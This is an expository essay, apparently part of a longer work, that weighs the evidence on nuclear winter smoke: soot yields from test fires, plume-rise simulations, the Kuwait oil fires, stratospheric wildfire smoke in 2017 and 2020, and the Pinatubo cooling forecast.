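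Fleischmann, Dod and colleagues (1988), in *The Use of Medium Scale Experiments to Determine Smoke Characteristics*, studied larger fires, with flames a few metres high. They burned 16 loads of wood, asphalt roofing shingles and fuel oil, some in the open and some in a room with one window. A stack of wooden sticks in the open turned 0.09 percent of its mass into smoke. Three such stacks in the room turned 2.0 percent of their mass into smoke in one test and 3.6 percent in the other, and the smoke was thick and black, like that of burning plastic. The window could admit enough air to burn about 0.07 kilograms of wood per second, almost exactly the measured rate, so the fire was using all the air it could get.

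Fuel oil did the opposite: in the same room, its smoke fell by more than half and its black carbon by nearly three quarters. The fire had enough air, and the hot room gave the soot more time to burn up before it escaped. The effect of an enclosure depended on the fuel, so someone who tested only wood would have got the direction of the change wrong for oil.

Some results for single materials did hold for mixtures. In *Smoke Emission and Burning Rates for Urban Structures*, Bryner and Mulholland (1991) burned stacks containing wood, gypsum and plastic. When the stacks burned freely, they produced as much smoke as one would expect from the plastic alone. A single measure of ventilation, based on the ratio of vent area to fuel surface, also described the results for sticks 0.64 and 3.81 centimetres thick. These findings give some support to estimating a city's smoke by adding up the contributions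 of its materials, at least when air is plentiful.

The table shows some of these results, along with newer figures from the National Academies review, converted to grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel.

| What burned | Black carbon (g per kg of fuel) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forests, average | 0.5 | National Academies |
| Wood stack in the open | 0.5 | Fleischmann and colleagues |
| Garbage | 1.4 | National Academies |
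| Polyurethane foam, small sample | 3.3 | Dod and colleagues |
| Buildings, recommended value | 7.7 | National Academies |
| Wood stacks in a room short of air | 11 and 26 | Fleischmann and colleagues |
| Oil burning on the sea | 39 to 53 | National Academies |
| Asphalt shingles | 62 and 100 | Fleischmann and colleagues |

The figures span a factor of 200, so the total for a city depends on what burns and how much air reaches it. The building value comes from a 2023 compilation by Amara Holder and colleagues, the main recent addition to the evidence on urban fuels. In their 2019 study of a war between India and Pakistan, Toon and colleagues assumed 20 grams per kilogram, which the National Academies committee described as more than 2.6 times the building average. That looks too high for ordinary building fires alone, but it is not absurd for a city, because wood fires short of air gave values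 both above and below 20, and cities also contain oil and asphalt.

Agreement between estimates of total black carbon is weak evidence that the factors behind them are right. Pittock and colleagues compared two estimates from the mid-1980s. A National Research Council panel assumed that 7.5 billion tonnes of urban fuel would burn, that a fifth of the smoke would be black carbon and that rain would remove half. Paul Crutzen and two colleagues assumed that 2.7 billion tonnes would burn, that the smoke would be much blacker and that rain would remove a third. Both groups estimated that 30 Tg of black carbon would remain in the air.

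### Fires larger than any laboratory

The largest of these test fires released about 1,000 kilowatts. *Soot from Solid Materials*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Brown, 2016), reproduces an estimate that a moderately built-up city centre would release about 640 kilowatts per square metre of ground. The largest test fire therefore released heat about as fast as roughly one and a half square metres of burning city centre, while a firestorm would cover several square kilometres.

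A fire's size matters because air has to travel inward from its edge. In the middle of a very large fire, fuel might give off gases faster than oxygen arrives, and more carbon could end up as soot. Brown asks whether the plume would contain enough oxygen at all, and says little is known about soot formed in and around a nuclear explosion, since most historical data come from tests over desert or ocean. Collapsed buildings add another difficulty, because rubble may smoulder or not burn at all. The National Academies committee listed oxygen-limited zones and burning rubble among the open questions, and noted that data on urban fuels still come mainly from experimental fires, usually in enclosures.

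The small tests can't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the soot from a firestorm. The interior of a firestorm might be both short of air and extremely hot. In the tests, lack of air multiplied the soot from wood, while heat helped burn up the soot from oil. Fleischmann and colleagues proposed separating the two effects by burning oil in a room with a window too small to supply enough air, and wood in a room with a large enough window. That would still be a fire in a single room, but it would show whether heat or lack of air has the stronger effect when both are present.

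## City fires, oil fires and plume simulations: does the smoke get high enough?

A fire's heat lifts its smoke, but a room-sized experiment can't show how high the smoke from a burning city would rise. The evidence comes from a few cities that burned in the Second World War, the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 and computer simulations. Much of the difference between their results is due to how much fuel a city holds and how moist the air above it is.

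### How a plume rises

Air above a fire is warmer and lighter than the air around it, so it rises. It expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre as it rises, while the surrounding air typically gets colder by only about 6°C per kilometre. The temperature difference therefore shrinks by about 4°C with every kilometre, and the plume stops roughly where the difference reaches zero. A dry plume would have to start about 56°C warmer than its surroundings to climb from 1 kilometre to 15 kilometres, near the bottom of the tropical stratosphere.

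That is the requirement for a plume that keeps to itself. Real plumes draw in outside air, which dilutes their heat, and narrow plumes dilute fastest. Tarshish and Romps, whose 2022 simulations the National Academies committee cites, estimated that mixing acts over a length ℓ of about five times the fire's radius. The starting excess then has to be

4ℓ × (e^(H/ℓ) − 1) degrees,

where H is the climb, here 14 kilometres, and ℓ is also in kilometres. A fire with a radius of 10 kilometres would need an excess of about 65°C, and one with a radius of 1 kilometre about 300°C. In their simulations, plumes from intense city fires were only about 20 to 30°C warmer than the surrounding air at a height of 1 kilometre. Without some other source of heat, such plumes would stop well short of the tropical stratosphere.

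Water vapour can supply that heat. Each gram of vapour that condenses in a kilogram of air warms the air by about 2.5°C. Air at 30°C and 60 percent relative humidity holds about 16 grams of vapour per kilogram, so it could warm by about 40°C if all the vapour condensed. This heat lifts ordinary thunderstorms to the top of the troposphere without any fire.

### The same water can wash out the soot

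Vapour that condenses also forms droplets and rain, which can carry soot back to the ground. Rain removes soot more easily as the soot ages and begins to attract water. The National Academies committee cites measurements in which wildfire soot underwent this change with a characteristic time of 29 hours. A plume reaches its full height in minutes to hours. After one hour only about 3 percent of the change would have happened, so perhaps most of the soot gets through the cloud before rain can easily remove it.

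But droplets also pick up soot by colliding with it, and particles in very dense smoke might gain coatings faster. Black rain fell on Hiroshima after the bombing, so rain removed some of the soot. The committee notes that no experimental data exist on how well rain removes soot from nuclear fires, and in 2025 it still called wet removal a major unknown.

The same cloud lifts soot and washes it out, so testing the two effects separately can mislead. Suppose a moist plume lifts ten times as much soot above 12 kilometres as a dry one. If rain in the plume then removes half of it, the stratosphere still receives five times as much soot as it would from the dry plume. If rain removes 95 percent, it receives only half as much. A simulation in which smoke cannot rain out can estimate how much soot the plume lifts, but not how much the rain removes.

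### Hamburg, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

On 27 July 1943, incendiary bombs started a firestorm in Hamburg. In a firestorm, many fires merge beneath a single column of rising air, which pulls in wind from all sides. The National Academies committee cites an estimate that the plume rose 9 to 12 kilometres. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a comparison of rival studies, places the bottom of the stratosphere at about 11 kilometres at Hamburg's latitude and 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. Hamburg's smoke may therefore have just entered the stratosphere, but a plume of the same height over Delhi would have stopped several kilometres short and could have reached it only if sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise further.

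The height of the Hiroshima plume is uncertain, although a photograph shows it about three hours after the explosion. At Nagasaki, a more powerful bomb burned only about a quarter as much ground, and no firestorm formed. The committee mentions several possible reasons: less fuel, gaps that stopped the fire from spreading, and hills that shielded parts of the city from the bomb's heat. These two attacks, only one of which caused a firestorm, are a poor basis for estimating how often nuclear attacks on cities would cause firestorms.

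US government analysts used the wartime fires to derive rough conditions for a firestorm. At least half the buildings in an area of 1.3 square kilometres or more must burn at once, the wind must be below 3.6 metres per second, and there must be at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The amount of fuel is uncertain even for Hamburg. Hess gives 120 to 470 kilograms of wood per square metre, depending on the city block, whereas a 1986 simulation of the firestorm used about 26. Averaging over streets and open ground might explain part of the gap, but the lower figure is below the 40-kilogram minimum.

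The city fires of the Second World War also can't show whether smoke from burning cities cools the planet. Modellers who expect nuclear winter estimate that the fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together put at most about 5 percent as much smoke into the stratosphere as a hundred nuclear-ignited firestorms would. Instruments of the 1940s could not have detected its effect on the climate.

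### The Kuwait forecast

In early 1991, retreating Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Several of the scientists behind the nuclear winter hypothesis had already forecast the effects of such fires. *Nature* reported calculations by Paul Crutzen in which smoke covered half the Northern Hemisphere and cooled the ground beneath it by 5 to 10°C after 100 days. Newspapers reported that Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and others expected effects like those of nuclear winter if 300 to 500 wells burned for a few months. On television, Sagan compared the likely result to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to the "year without a summer". Fred Singer, the physicist debating him, predicted that the smoke would rise only about 900 metres and rain out within three to five days.

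The fires easily met the forecasters' conditions, since crews didn't cap the last well until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke studied the smoke from research aircraft and estimated that the wells emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The smoke generally rose to about 3 kilometres and occasionally to 6, but the stratosphere began at about 13. At its thickest, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight. Sagan later conceded that the forecast had been wrong. He said that noon was pitch black and temperatures fell by 4 to 6°C over the Persian Gulf, but that little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia was spared. Singer was also wrong about the height, but he was closer about the consequences.

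The smoke stayed low partly because the heat came from hundreds of separate fires. Together, the Kuwaiti wells burned about 5 million barrels of oil a day and released roughly 350 gigawatts. The Hamburg firestorm may have released nearly 900 gigawatts from some 12 square kilometres, which would make it about 1,600 times as powerful as an average well. Plumes from fires as small as the wells mix quickly with outside air and lose their buoyancy. The wells also emitted sulfur dioxide at more than half the rate of all US power stations combined. Sulfate formed from this gas probably coated the soot and helped clouds remove it.

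The wells also produced too little soot to cause a global nuclear winter, even if all of it had risen into the stratosphere. At 3,400 tonnes a day, they would have needed four years to produce the 5 Tg in the standard India–Pakistan case. They burned for less than a year, and crews were steadily putting them out during that time.

Critics of nuclear winter treat the Kuwait oil fires as evidence against the whole chain. Forecasters had applied the same reasoning to Kuwait as to nuclear war, expecting the smoke to absorb sunlight, warm and rise before rain could remove it, and their forecast failed in this first large test. This self-lofting remains central to nuclear winter. *Reply to comments on "Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts"* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) reproduces a referee's comment on the modern India–Pakistan simulations that the lofting of black carbon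 "completely governs the result".

Defenders of the theory reply that only the assumed height of the smoke was wrong. It became dark and cold beneath the smoke, so the link from smoke to cooling held in that region. Rain washed out the smoke low in the troposphere, as the theory implies.

The defenders are mostly right about the physics. The oil well fires provide little evidence of how high a firestorm would carry its smoke, and the failure of one link doesn't weaken the evidence for the later ones. But the Kuwait fires show that soot 3 to 6 kilometres up, even under a desert sun, does not reliably lift itself into the stratosphere. They also count against the judgement of the forecasters, who treated the height as more or less known although nobody had tested it for fires of this kind. Because each step of the forecast depended on the one before, that mistake was enough to make the final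 forecast wrong.

### Los Alamos and its critics

Modern simulations usually avoid the problem by starting the soot higher. In 2014, Mills and colleagues placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres over India and Pakistan. They took the height from simulations of the Hamburg fire and of a Canadian wildfire, and assumed that rain had already removed 20 percent of the soot. In their simulation, 60 to 70 percent of it was in the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

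Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos calculated the height instead. Hess recounts that they used the same climate model but first simulated an explosion and fire over a 10-by-10-kilometre area. They chose a suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had data on its buildings and partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to target a foreign city. The bomb's cloud rose to about 13 kilometres in under four minutes, which matches records from nuclear tests. But most of the soot came from the fires and stayed below 9 kilometres. In the climate model, rain removed 78 percent of that low soot within two months.

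The two groups had similar soot totals, about 3.7 Tg at Los Alamos and 5 Tg for the other group. But a smaller share of the Los Alamos soot got high enough, with only about 6 percent starting above 12 kilometres.

In 2019, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the suburb in the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel for a firestorm. They calculated that it had 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the target area and 9.1 over the whole area, far below the 40 needed. They also objected to the simulated wind and to the stable, dry air, which ruled out any heat from condensation. Their final objection was that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the great wartime fires lasted for hours.

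Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, answered that their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, which is within the firestorm limit. They agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of condensation needed more research. But they argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, which are mostly concrete, and that a short simulation was enough because most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is released early. They also ran new simulations with more fuel. Hess reports that 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre only doubled the soot, and 720 kilograms raised it only sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen.

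The Los Alamos group called its soot estimate of 3.7 Tg an upper bound because the calculation assumed that all the burned fuel became black carbon. The group estimated that this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing 3.7 Tg by 10 to 100 leaves 0.04 to 0.37 Tg, so the war would put little soot into the stratosphere even if all of it rose that far. The argument is strong for a city with as little fuel as the Atlanta suburb.

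The argument is much weaker for a denser city. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is the total mass multiplied by the share that rises high enough, and an upper bound on the mass does not limit the share. Fuel affects both, because it supplies the soot and the heat that lifts it. Adding moisture would raise the share further. A calculation can therefore overestimate the total soot and still underestimate how much reaches the stratosphere.

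The point about concrete is harder to dismiss, since rubble may burn poorly or not at all. In the Los Alamos model, rubble starved the centre of the fire of oxygen and left a burning ring that could not become a firestorm. The National Academies committee lists this interaction between blast and fire among the key uncertainties. Neither an inventory of a standing city's fuel nor a laboratory test of how well the materials burn can capture it.

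The case for a short simulation is less convincing. Paper and other fine fuels burn first, but Hiroshima's firestorm took hours to develop. A forty-minute simulation could miss the period when the plume is strongest, at least in a city that can sustain a firestorm.

### Fuel, wind and moisture

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) later varied the disputed assumptions, simulating individual fire plumes and then putting the resulting black carbon into a global model. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot stayed in the troposphere, disappeared quickly and had no average global effect. With 160 kilograms per square metre and a hundred simultaneous fires like the historical firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Wagman's group worked at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory,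 but its results support Reisner when there is little fuel and Robock when there is a lot, so they only partly fit the institutional split that Ross describes.

Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, focused on how weather affects the height smoke reaches. They ran sixteen simulations of 90-minute fires with radii of 2 and 4 kilometres, chosen to represent weapons of 15 and 100 kilotons. They varied the wind from 0.5 to 7.5 metres per second and the relative humidity from zero to 75 percent. Moisture had the largest effect and raised the smoke, while faster wind lowered it.

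The simulated fires burned logging debris, the densest fuel the model offered, at 13 kilograms per square metre. It burned quickly, giving a burst of heat that soon tapered off, so the fires resembled wildfires more than burning cities. The simulated smoke also could not seed clouds or be washed out by rain.

Tarshish and Romps tested the dry-air objection most directly. They approximated the Los Alamos fire and atmosphere and changed only the moisture. In dry air the soot settled at about 5 kilometres. At 70 percent relative humidity it reached the bottom of the stratosphere, at 12 kilometres in this case. Any humidity above 50 percent was enough for the soot to get there, and the plume closely resembled the dry one only at 20 percent or below. Robock and his colleagues were right that leaving out condensation could change the answer, though this simulation could not remove soot by rain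 either.

The table compares the amounts of fuel in these studies.

| Fuel (kg per square metre) | Where the figure comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Original Los Alamos simulation, dry air | Most soot below 9 km |
| 10 | Wagman and colleagues, low case | Soot quickly removed from the troposphere |
| 13 | Redfern and colleagues | Smoke higher in moist air, lower in wind |
| 40 | Wartime rule for a firestorm | Not a simulation |
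| 126 to 945 | Toon's estimates for 50 Indian and Pakistani targets | Not a simulation |
| 160 | Wagman and colleagues, high case | Soot reaches the stratosphere |

The smoke's height depends on how fast the fuel burns as well as how much there is. Ten kilograms of wood on a square metre releases about 40 kilowatts if it burns in one hour, but only about 10 if it takes four. Tarshish and Romps used 40 kilowatts per square metre, and Wagman's weakest fire released 10. This difference probably helps explain why similar amounts of fuel gave such different smoke heights in moist air.

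The height that smoke reaches may also change abruptly with heat. In simulations of extreme wildfires presented in 2026, storm clouds suddenly began to form when the fire's heat passed about 50 kilowatts per square metre. Estimates for the Hiroshima and Hamburg fires are about 20 and 70, on either side of that value. A city fire could well have another threshold, because a city has a different shape and burns for longer. But if city fires do have a threshold, a modest error in the burning rate could change whether a simulation keeps the soot low or lifts it into the stratosphere.

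Plume models have some support from observation. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a 2025 simulation that reproduced the heights of Australian wildfire plumes once it included the heat and moisture from the fires. The National Academies committee judged that current models can simulate how high a plume rises if modellers know the weather and the fire well enough. For a city fire after a nuclear attack, they would need to know how the heat, moisture and smoke it releases change from minute to minute, and nobody has measured those.

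## Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere as a test of lofting and lifetime

Forest fires in western North America in August 2017 and in south-eastern Australia around New Year 2020 put so much smoke into the stratosphere that satellites could follow it for months. These fires are partial end-to-end tests, because burning, rise and removal happened together in real weather. They also test whether smoke can keep climbing in sunlight after the fire's own heat has stopped lifting it, a question that plume simulations leave open.

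### How sunlight lifts smoke

Self-lofting begins when black carbon in smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. The warmed air rises, carrying the smoke with it, until it cools to the temperature of the surrounding air. Sunlight then heats it again. This process can lift smoke for weeks, whereas the heat of the fire itself lifts it for minutes or hours.

Ohneiser, Ansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-lofting of wildfire smoke in the troposphere and stratosphere*, calculate the speed of ascent in two steps. They first work out how much sunlight a smoke layer absorbs, which gives its rate of warming. They then use the potential temperature of the surrounding air, which is the temperature that air would have if it sank to near sea level without gaining or losing heat. Potential temperature increases with height, and heated smoke rises to the level that matches its own:

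ascent per day = daily gain in potential temperature ÷ increase in potential temperature per kilometre

Potential temperature increases with height by about 5°C per kilometre in the troposphere, but by 40°C per kilometre at a height of 30 kilometres. One Australian smoke plume gained 6°C of potential temperature a day. At that rate, smoke would climb 1.2 kilometres a day in the troposphere but only 0.15 kilometres a day at a height of 30 kilometres.

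Smoke lasts longer the higher it rises. It escapes the rain, and it can also climb above the lowest part of the stratosphere, where air outside the tropics drifts towards the poles and sinks out within months. Smoke above this layer can spread towards the equator, where it takes much longer to leave the stratosphere.

The share of black carbon affects all of these steps. The black carbon in a gram of smoke that is 2 percent black carbon absorbs a fiftieth as much light as a gram of pure soot. Some organic matter also absorbs blue and ultraviolet light, but sunlight can destroy that ability within hours.

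Ohneiser and colleagues found that the speed also depends strongly on the layer's optical depth, thickness and height. Bright cloud below the smoke makes it rise faster by reflecting sunlight back up through it. As smoke spreads out, it heats the air less and rises more slowly. The height it reaches therefore depends on the initial amount of smoke, and in the Canadian climate model CanESM5, larger injections rise further.

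### Western North America, 2017

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia and Washington State produced several pyrocumulonimbus clouds, thunderclouds that form in the heat of a fire. Torres, Bhartia and colleagues (2020), in *Stratospheric Injection of Massive Smoke Plume From Canadian Boreal Fires in 2017*, estimate that the smoke in the stratosphere peaked at 268,000 tonnes, give or take 86,000. About a tenth of it was there on 13 August, and the rest arrived over the next two days, faster by day than by night. This suggests that sunlight caused much of the lifting, although the night-time rates are inferred, because the satellite camera saw only the sunlit side of the Earth.

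*Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019) compared satellite measurements of the same smoke with a climate model. The smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could detect it for more than eight months. The model best matched the measurements with 0.3 Tg of smoke containing 2 percent black carbon. With the same mass of smoke but 1 percent black carbon, the simulated plume reached only 18 kilometres, and with 5 percent it reached 25. If the 2 percent estimate is right, about 6,000 tonnes of black carbon lifted a plume of about 300,000 tonnes.

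Brian Toon and Alan Robock were among the paper's authors. In *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a University of Colorado news release, Toon said that scientists had predicted the rise of smoke in the 1980s but had never observed it before 2017. That is a little too strong, since another group had reported evidence of self-lofting after Australian fires in 2009. But the prediction came decades before the data, so the observations are a success for the theory.

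The simulations are less of a success at predicting the smoke's height. Yu and colleagues chose a black carbon share of 2 percent because it made the simulated smoke rise at the observed rate, so a match in height was nearly guaranteed. Observations they did not use for fitting provide better support. The 2 percent share agrees with measurements in smoke from a 2013 California fire, and the same simulation roughly reproduced the smoke's spread towards the equator, while a simulation without heating did not.

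The inferred share of black carbon also depends on how much light each gram absorbs. The smoke rises because it is heated, and the heating depends on the mass of black carbon multiplied by the absorption per gram. Ohneiser and colleagues cite an estimate that mixing black carbon with other material inside the same particle raises its absorption by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. A model that omits this effect would need about 3 percent black carbon to produce the same rise as a model that includes it with 2 percent. The 2017 fires therefore test the two quantities jointly, so errors in them could offset each other and go unnoticed.

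### How long did the smoke last?

Yu and colleagues found that the smoke had a lifetime of about 150 days in the stratosphere, whereas their standard model gave 250. They attributed the difference to reactions that destroy organic matter, and represented them all as a single reaction with ozone. They then adjusted the reaction's probability until the simulated decay matched the observations. A probability ten times higher would have cut the simulated lifetime to 30 to 50 days.

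Martinsson, Friberg and colleagues (2022), in *Five-satellite-sensor study of the rapid decline of wildfire smoke in the stratosphere*, estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the smoke's optical depth disappeared much faster, with a half-life of about 10 days, perhaps because sunlight broke up the organic matter. The 150-day estimate relies mainly on an instrument that looks sideways through the atmosphere, and so through a great deal of smoke. Martinsson and colleagues argue that such instruments are inadequate for the first month or two, when the smoke is too thick to see through. They used a satellite laser that points almost straight down, and corrected for the light that the smoke blocked.

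The smoke also faded relative to the water vapour that had risen with it. Mixing with clean air dilutes both, so this suggests fairly convincingly that something was destroying the smoke. The two lifetimes may be compatible if most of the organic matter disappeared in weeks and the 150-day lifetime applies to the remainder.

The dispute matters for nuclear winter mainly because most simulations have ignored organic matter, assuming that sunlight quickly destroys it. Yu and colleagues thought the long-lasting smoke of 2017 cast doubt on this assumption, and Toon said the cooling might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted. If Martinsson's group is right, the assumption looks more plausible. Either way, we can't directly measure the lifetime of black carbon from these fires, because it doesn't break down in the same way as organic matter.

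### Australia, 2019–2020

The Australian fires burned 5.8 million hectares and put more smoke into the stratosphere than any other fires in the satellite era. Khaykin, Legras and colleagues (2020), in *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex*, estimated the mass at 0.4 ± 0.2 Tg. The National Academies committee lists this alongside two other estimates, 0.9 Tg and 2.1 ± 1.0 Tg. The estimates differ fivefold partly because the groups counted different smoke. Khaykin and colleagues included only smoke above an altitude of 12 to 17 kilometres, and their sideways-looking instrument missed some of the thickest smoke until mid-February.

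One patch of smoke formed an unusual bubble about 1,000 kilometres wide and 4 kilometres tall, which travelled 66,000 kilometres and reached a height of about 35 kilometres in three months. It climbed 0.45 kilometres a day at first and 0.2 kilometres a day on average. Most of the smoke stayed below about 22 kilometres.

The bubble stayed together because its own heating had set the air around it spinning. The resulting vortex made a full turn about every 36 hours and lasted for some 60 turns. It kept the smoke concentrated, so the heating stayed strong and the smoke kept rising. Laboratory measurements of soot could not have revealed this interaction between the absorption of light and the movement of air. Reproducing the vortex from beginning to end in climate models has been difficult. The European weather forecasting system captured it mainly because satellite observations kept correcting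 the forecast.

The smoke warmed the stratosphere only slightly. *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo* (2022) compares the effect with that of the 1991 eruption of a volcano in the Philippines. According to Scimex's *Aussie bushfires linked to largest stratospheric warming in 3 decades*, a summary of that work, the observed rise was about 0.7°C and the modelled rise about 0.65°C. For comparison, the National Academies committee cites simulations in which soot from a regional war heats parts of the stratosphere by up to 80°C. (The Australian smoke also appears to have thinned the ozone layer.)

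In 2021, Yu's group inferred from the rise of the Australian smoke that 2.5 percent of it was black carbon. The group had used the same method for the 2017 fires and found a similar share, so the first result is less likely to have been a fluke. But both estimates relied on much the same model, so they could share an error in the absorption per gram of black carbon.

### What fraction of the smoke got through?

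The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate an injection efficiency, the fraction of a fire's smoke that reaches the stratosphere. Plume modellers disagree about this fraction for city fires, so a measured value for any large fire would be useful.

The committee started with satellite estimates that the fires released 175 ± 50 Tg of carbon. Dry vegetation is about half carbon, so about 350 Tg of it burned. At 18.5 ± 14.4 grams of fine particles per kilogram burned, that would make about 6.5 Tg of smoke. The committee drew random values from each range and discarded negative emission factors, which are impossible but make up about a tenth of the draws. This raised the average to 7.5 ± 5.0 Tg. It then averaged the three published estimates of smoke in the stratosphere to get 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg. Dividing random draws of the stratospheric mass by draws of the emitted mass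 gave an efficiency, the fraction of smoke that reached the stratosphere, of 0.28 ± 0.27.

The central value depends on how the ratio is calculated. Dividing 1.1 by 7.5 gives only 0.15, but the committee's average is nearly twice as high because draws with very little smoke at the surface produce very large ratios. Both numbers are defensible summaries of the same data, but readers would get quite different impressions from "about a quarter" and "about a seventh".

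One standard deviation either side of 0.28 runs from 0.01 to 0.55, or from almost none of the smoke to more than half. That range includes both of the competing estimates for cities. The Los Alamos simulation put about 6 percent of the soot above 12 kilometres, whereas the assumptions of Mills and colleagues imply that about half of it soon reached the stratosphere. We can't tell from the Australian fires which estimate is closer to the truth, even if we assume that cities burn like forests.

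Sampling more smoke would narrow the range much more than mapping the burned forest more accurately. The uncertainty is 78 percent of the value for smoke per kilogram of vegetation and 82 percent for the stratospheric mass, but only 29 percent for carbon burned.

Even a precise efficiency for the Australian fires would describe only one group of fires. The committee notes that many of them produced no pyrocumulonimbus clouds, and that counting only the most intense week would probably raise the efficiency. But researchers study these fires because so much of their smoke reached the stratosphere. Canada's 2023 fires burned an enormous area and produced many pyrocumulonimbus clouds, yet *Investigating the vertical extent of the 2023 summer Canadian wildfire impacts* (Zhang, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) found that any smoke that entered the stratosphere was too low or too short-lived to change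 its composition significantly. The efficiency seems to vary greatly from fire to fire, so an average from the famous cases is probably too high for fires in general.

### Would a burning city behave like a forest?

Some expect city smoke to rise higher than wildfire smoke because it is blacker. The studies of the 1980s assumed a share of black carbon around ten times what Yu's group inferred for the wildfires. Yu and colleagues note that estimates for burning cities are typically about 0.05 Tg of black carbon per weapon, roughly eight times as much as the 2017 fires lofted. In nuclear winter simulations, such smoke rises to 50 kilometres or more. On this view, wildfires are a conservative test, because if smoke with so little black carbon can climb 11 kilometres, blacker smoke should climb further.

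The opposing argument is that war simulations assume too much black carbon in the smoke. Some assume pure black carbon, which the National Academies committee says would rise extremely fast and stay up longer. No city fire emits pure black carbon, and cities contain a lot of wood, whose smoke can have as little black carbon as a wildfire's.

This second argument is right about composition, but it is weaker against simulations that start with a fixed mass of black carbon. If a war put 5 Tg of black carbon into the stratosphere, any organic matter would be additional, and the black carbon would still absorb about as much sunlight, or more if the organics coated it. The organics might still make the particles heavier, so that they fell sooner. The objection is much stronger if the 5 Tg is a mass of mixed smoke, because most of the absorbing material that the simulations assume would then be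 missing.

The height at which smoke starts probably matters more than its colour, which the two sides argue about. Kuwait's oil smoke was far blacker than forest smoke but mostly stayed below 6 kilometres, while the 2017 smoke began its slow climb at about 12 kilometres. The National Academies committee cites simulations in which the rise and lifetime of wildfire smoke depended most on the height of injection. Ohneiser and colleagues suggest that thick smoke can sometimes compensate for a low start. They think smoke from Siberian fires in 2019 rose from the lower or middle troposphere to the stratosphere over several days, with little help from fire clouds. Others attribute most of that stratospheric layer to the Raikoke volcano, which erupted the same summer. If Ohneiser's group is right, soot that a city fire left at 6 or 8 kilometres might still reach the stratosphere, unless rain removed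 it first.

### Links that the fires did not test

The wildfires did not test how much soot a city produces or whether it would sustain a firestorm. They tested removal by rain only in combination with the other processes that determine how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. An efficiency of 0.28 would not show how much of the other 72 percent rained out and how much never rose high enough, and those proportions could be different over a city.

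The wildfires also tested self-lofting only at a small scale. The Australian fires put up 0.9 Tg of smoke, of which 2.5 percent, or about 0.02 Tg, was black carbon. That is less than half a percent of the amount in the standard India–Pakistan case. A single city's plume would contain about 0.05 Tg, only about twice as much as the Australian smoke, so applying the result to that plume's first days is not a huge extrapolation. The extrapolation is much bigger once dozens of plumes have merged and warmed the whole stratosphere by tens of degrees, because that warming would change the winds that carry the smoke.

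Observations of the fires also cannot establish how long black carbon would last at the heights that war simulations predict. For the same 5 Tg of black carbon, the National Academies committee reports e-folding times of 2 to 3 years in one climate model and about 8 years in another. Most of the wildfire smoke stayed far below 50 kilometres and faded within months, so it is little help in choosing between the two models.

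## Volcanic eruptions: the Pinatubo forecast and the Hunga surprise

The wildfires of 2017 and 2020 put too little smoke into the stratosphere to show much about cooling at the ground. Large volcanic eruptions are a better test of that link. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets of sulfuric acid. The droplets spread around the world, reflected sunlight and cooled the surface. A group of climate modellers published a forecast of that cooling before most of it happened.

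### The forecast and the outcome

By September 1991, early measurements suggested that the cloud was about 1.7 times as strong as the one from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. James Hansen and three colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies put a cloud of roughly that strength into a climate model they had already used to forecast greenhouse warming. Climate scientists measure the strength of such a cloud by its forcing, the change it makes to the Earth's energy balance before temperatures respond. The assumed cloud's forcing peaked at about 4 watts per square metre, less than 2 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

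Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, predicted that intense cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. They predicted a drop of about half a degree Celsius, enough to outweigh even a developing El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), but warned that the El Niño might delay the coldest point until 1993. They also estimated the effects on the coming Soviet winter and on the date of the next spring's cherry blossom.

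The forecast appeared six months after the eruption, according to Zimmer (1994) in the magazine *Discover*. Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" in a Christian Science Monitor article, *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, months before the predicted low point. Nobody could have adjusted the model to fit an outcome that had not happened yet. Yu's group, by contrast, had fitted their simulation of the 2017 wildfire smoke to its observed rise.

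Global surface temperature was lowest in September to November 1992, at about 0.5°C below its level before the eruption. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a 1993 news item in the journal *Science*, credited the result with "validating at least one component" of the models used to predict greenhouse warming. Estimates of the peak cooling vary slightly with the data used. *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024) cites about 0.4°C, between June and October 1992.

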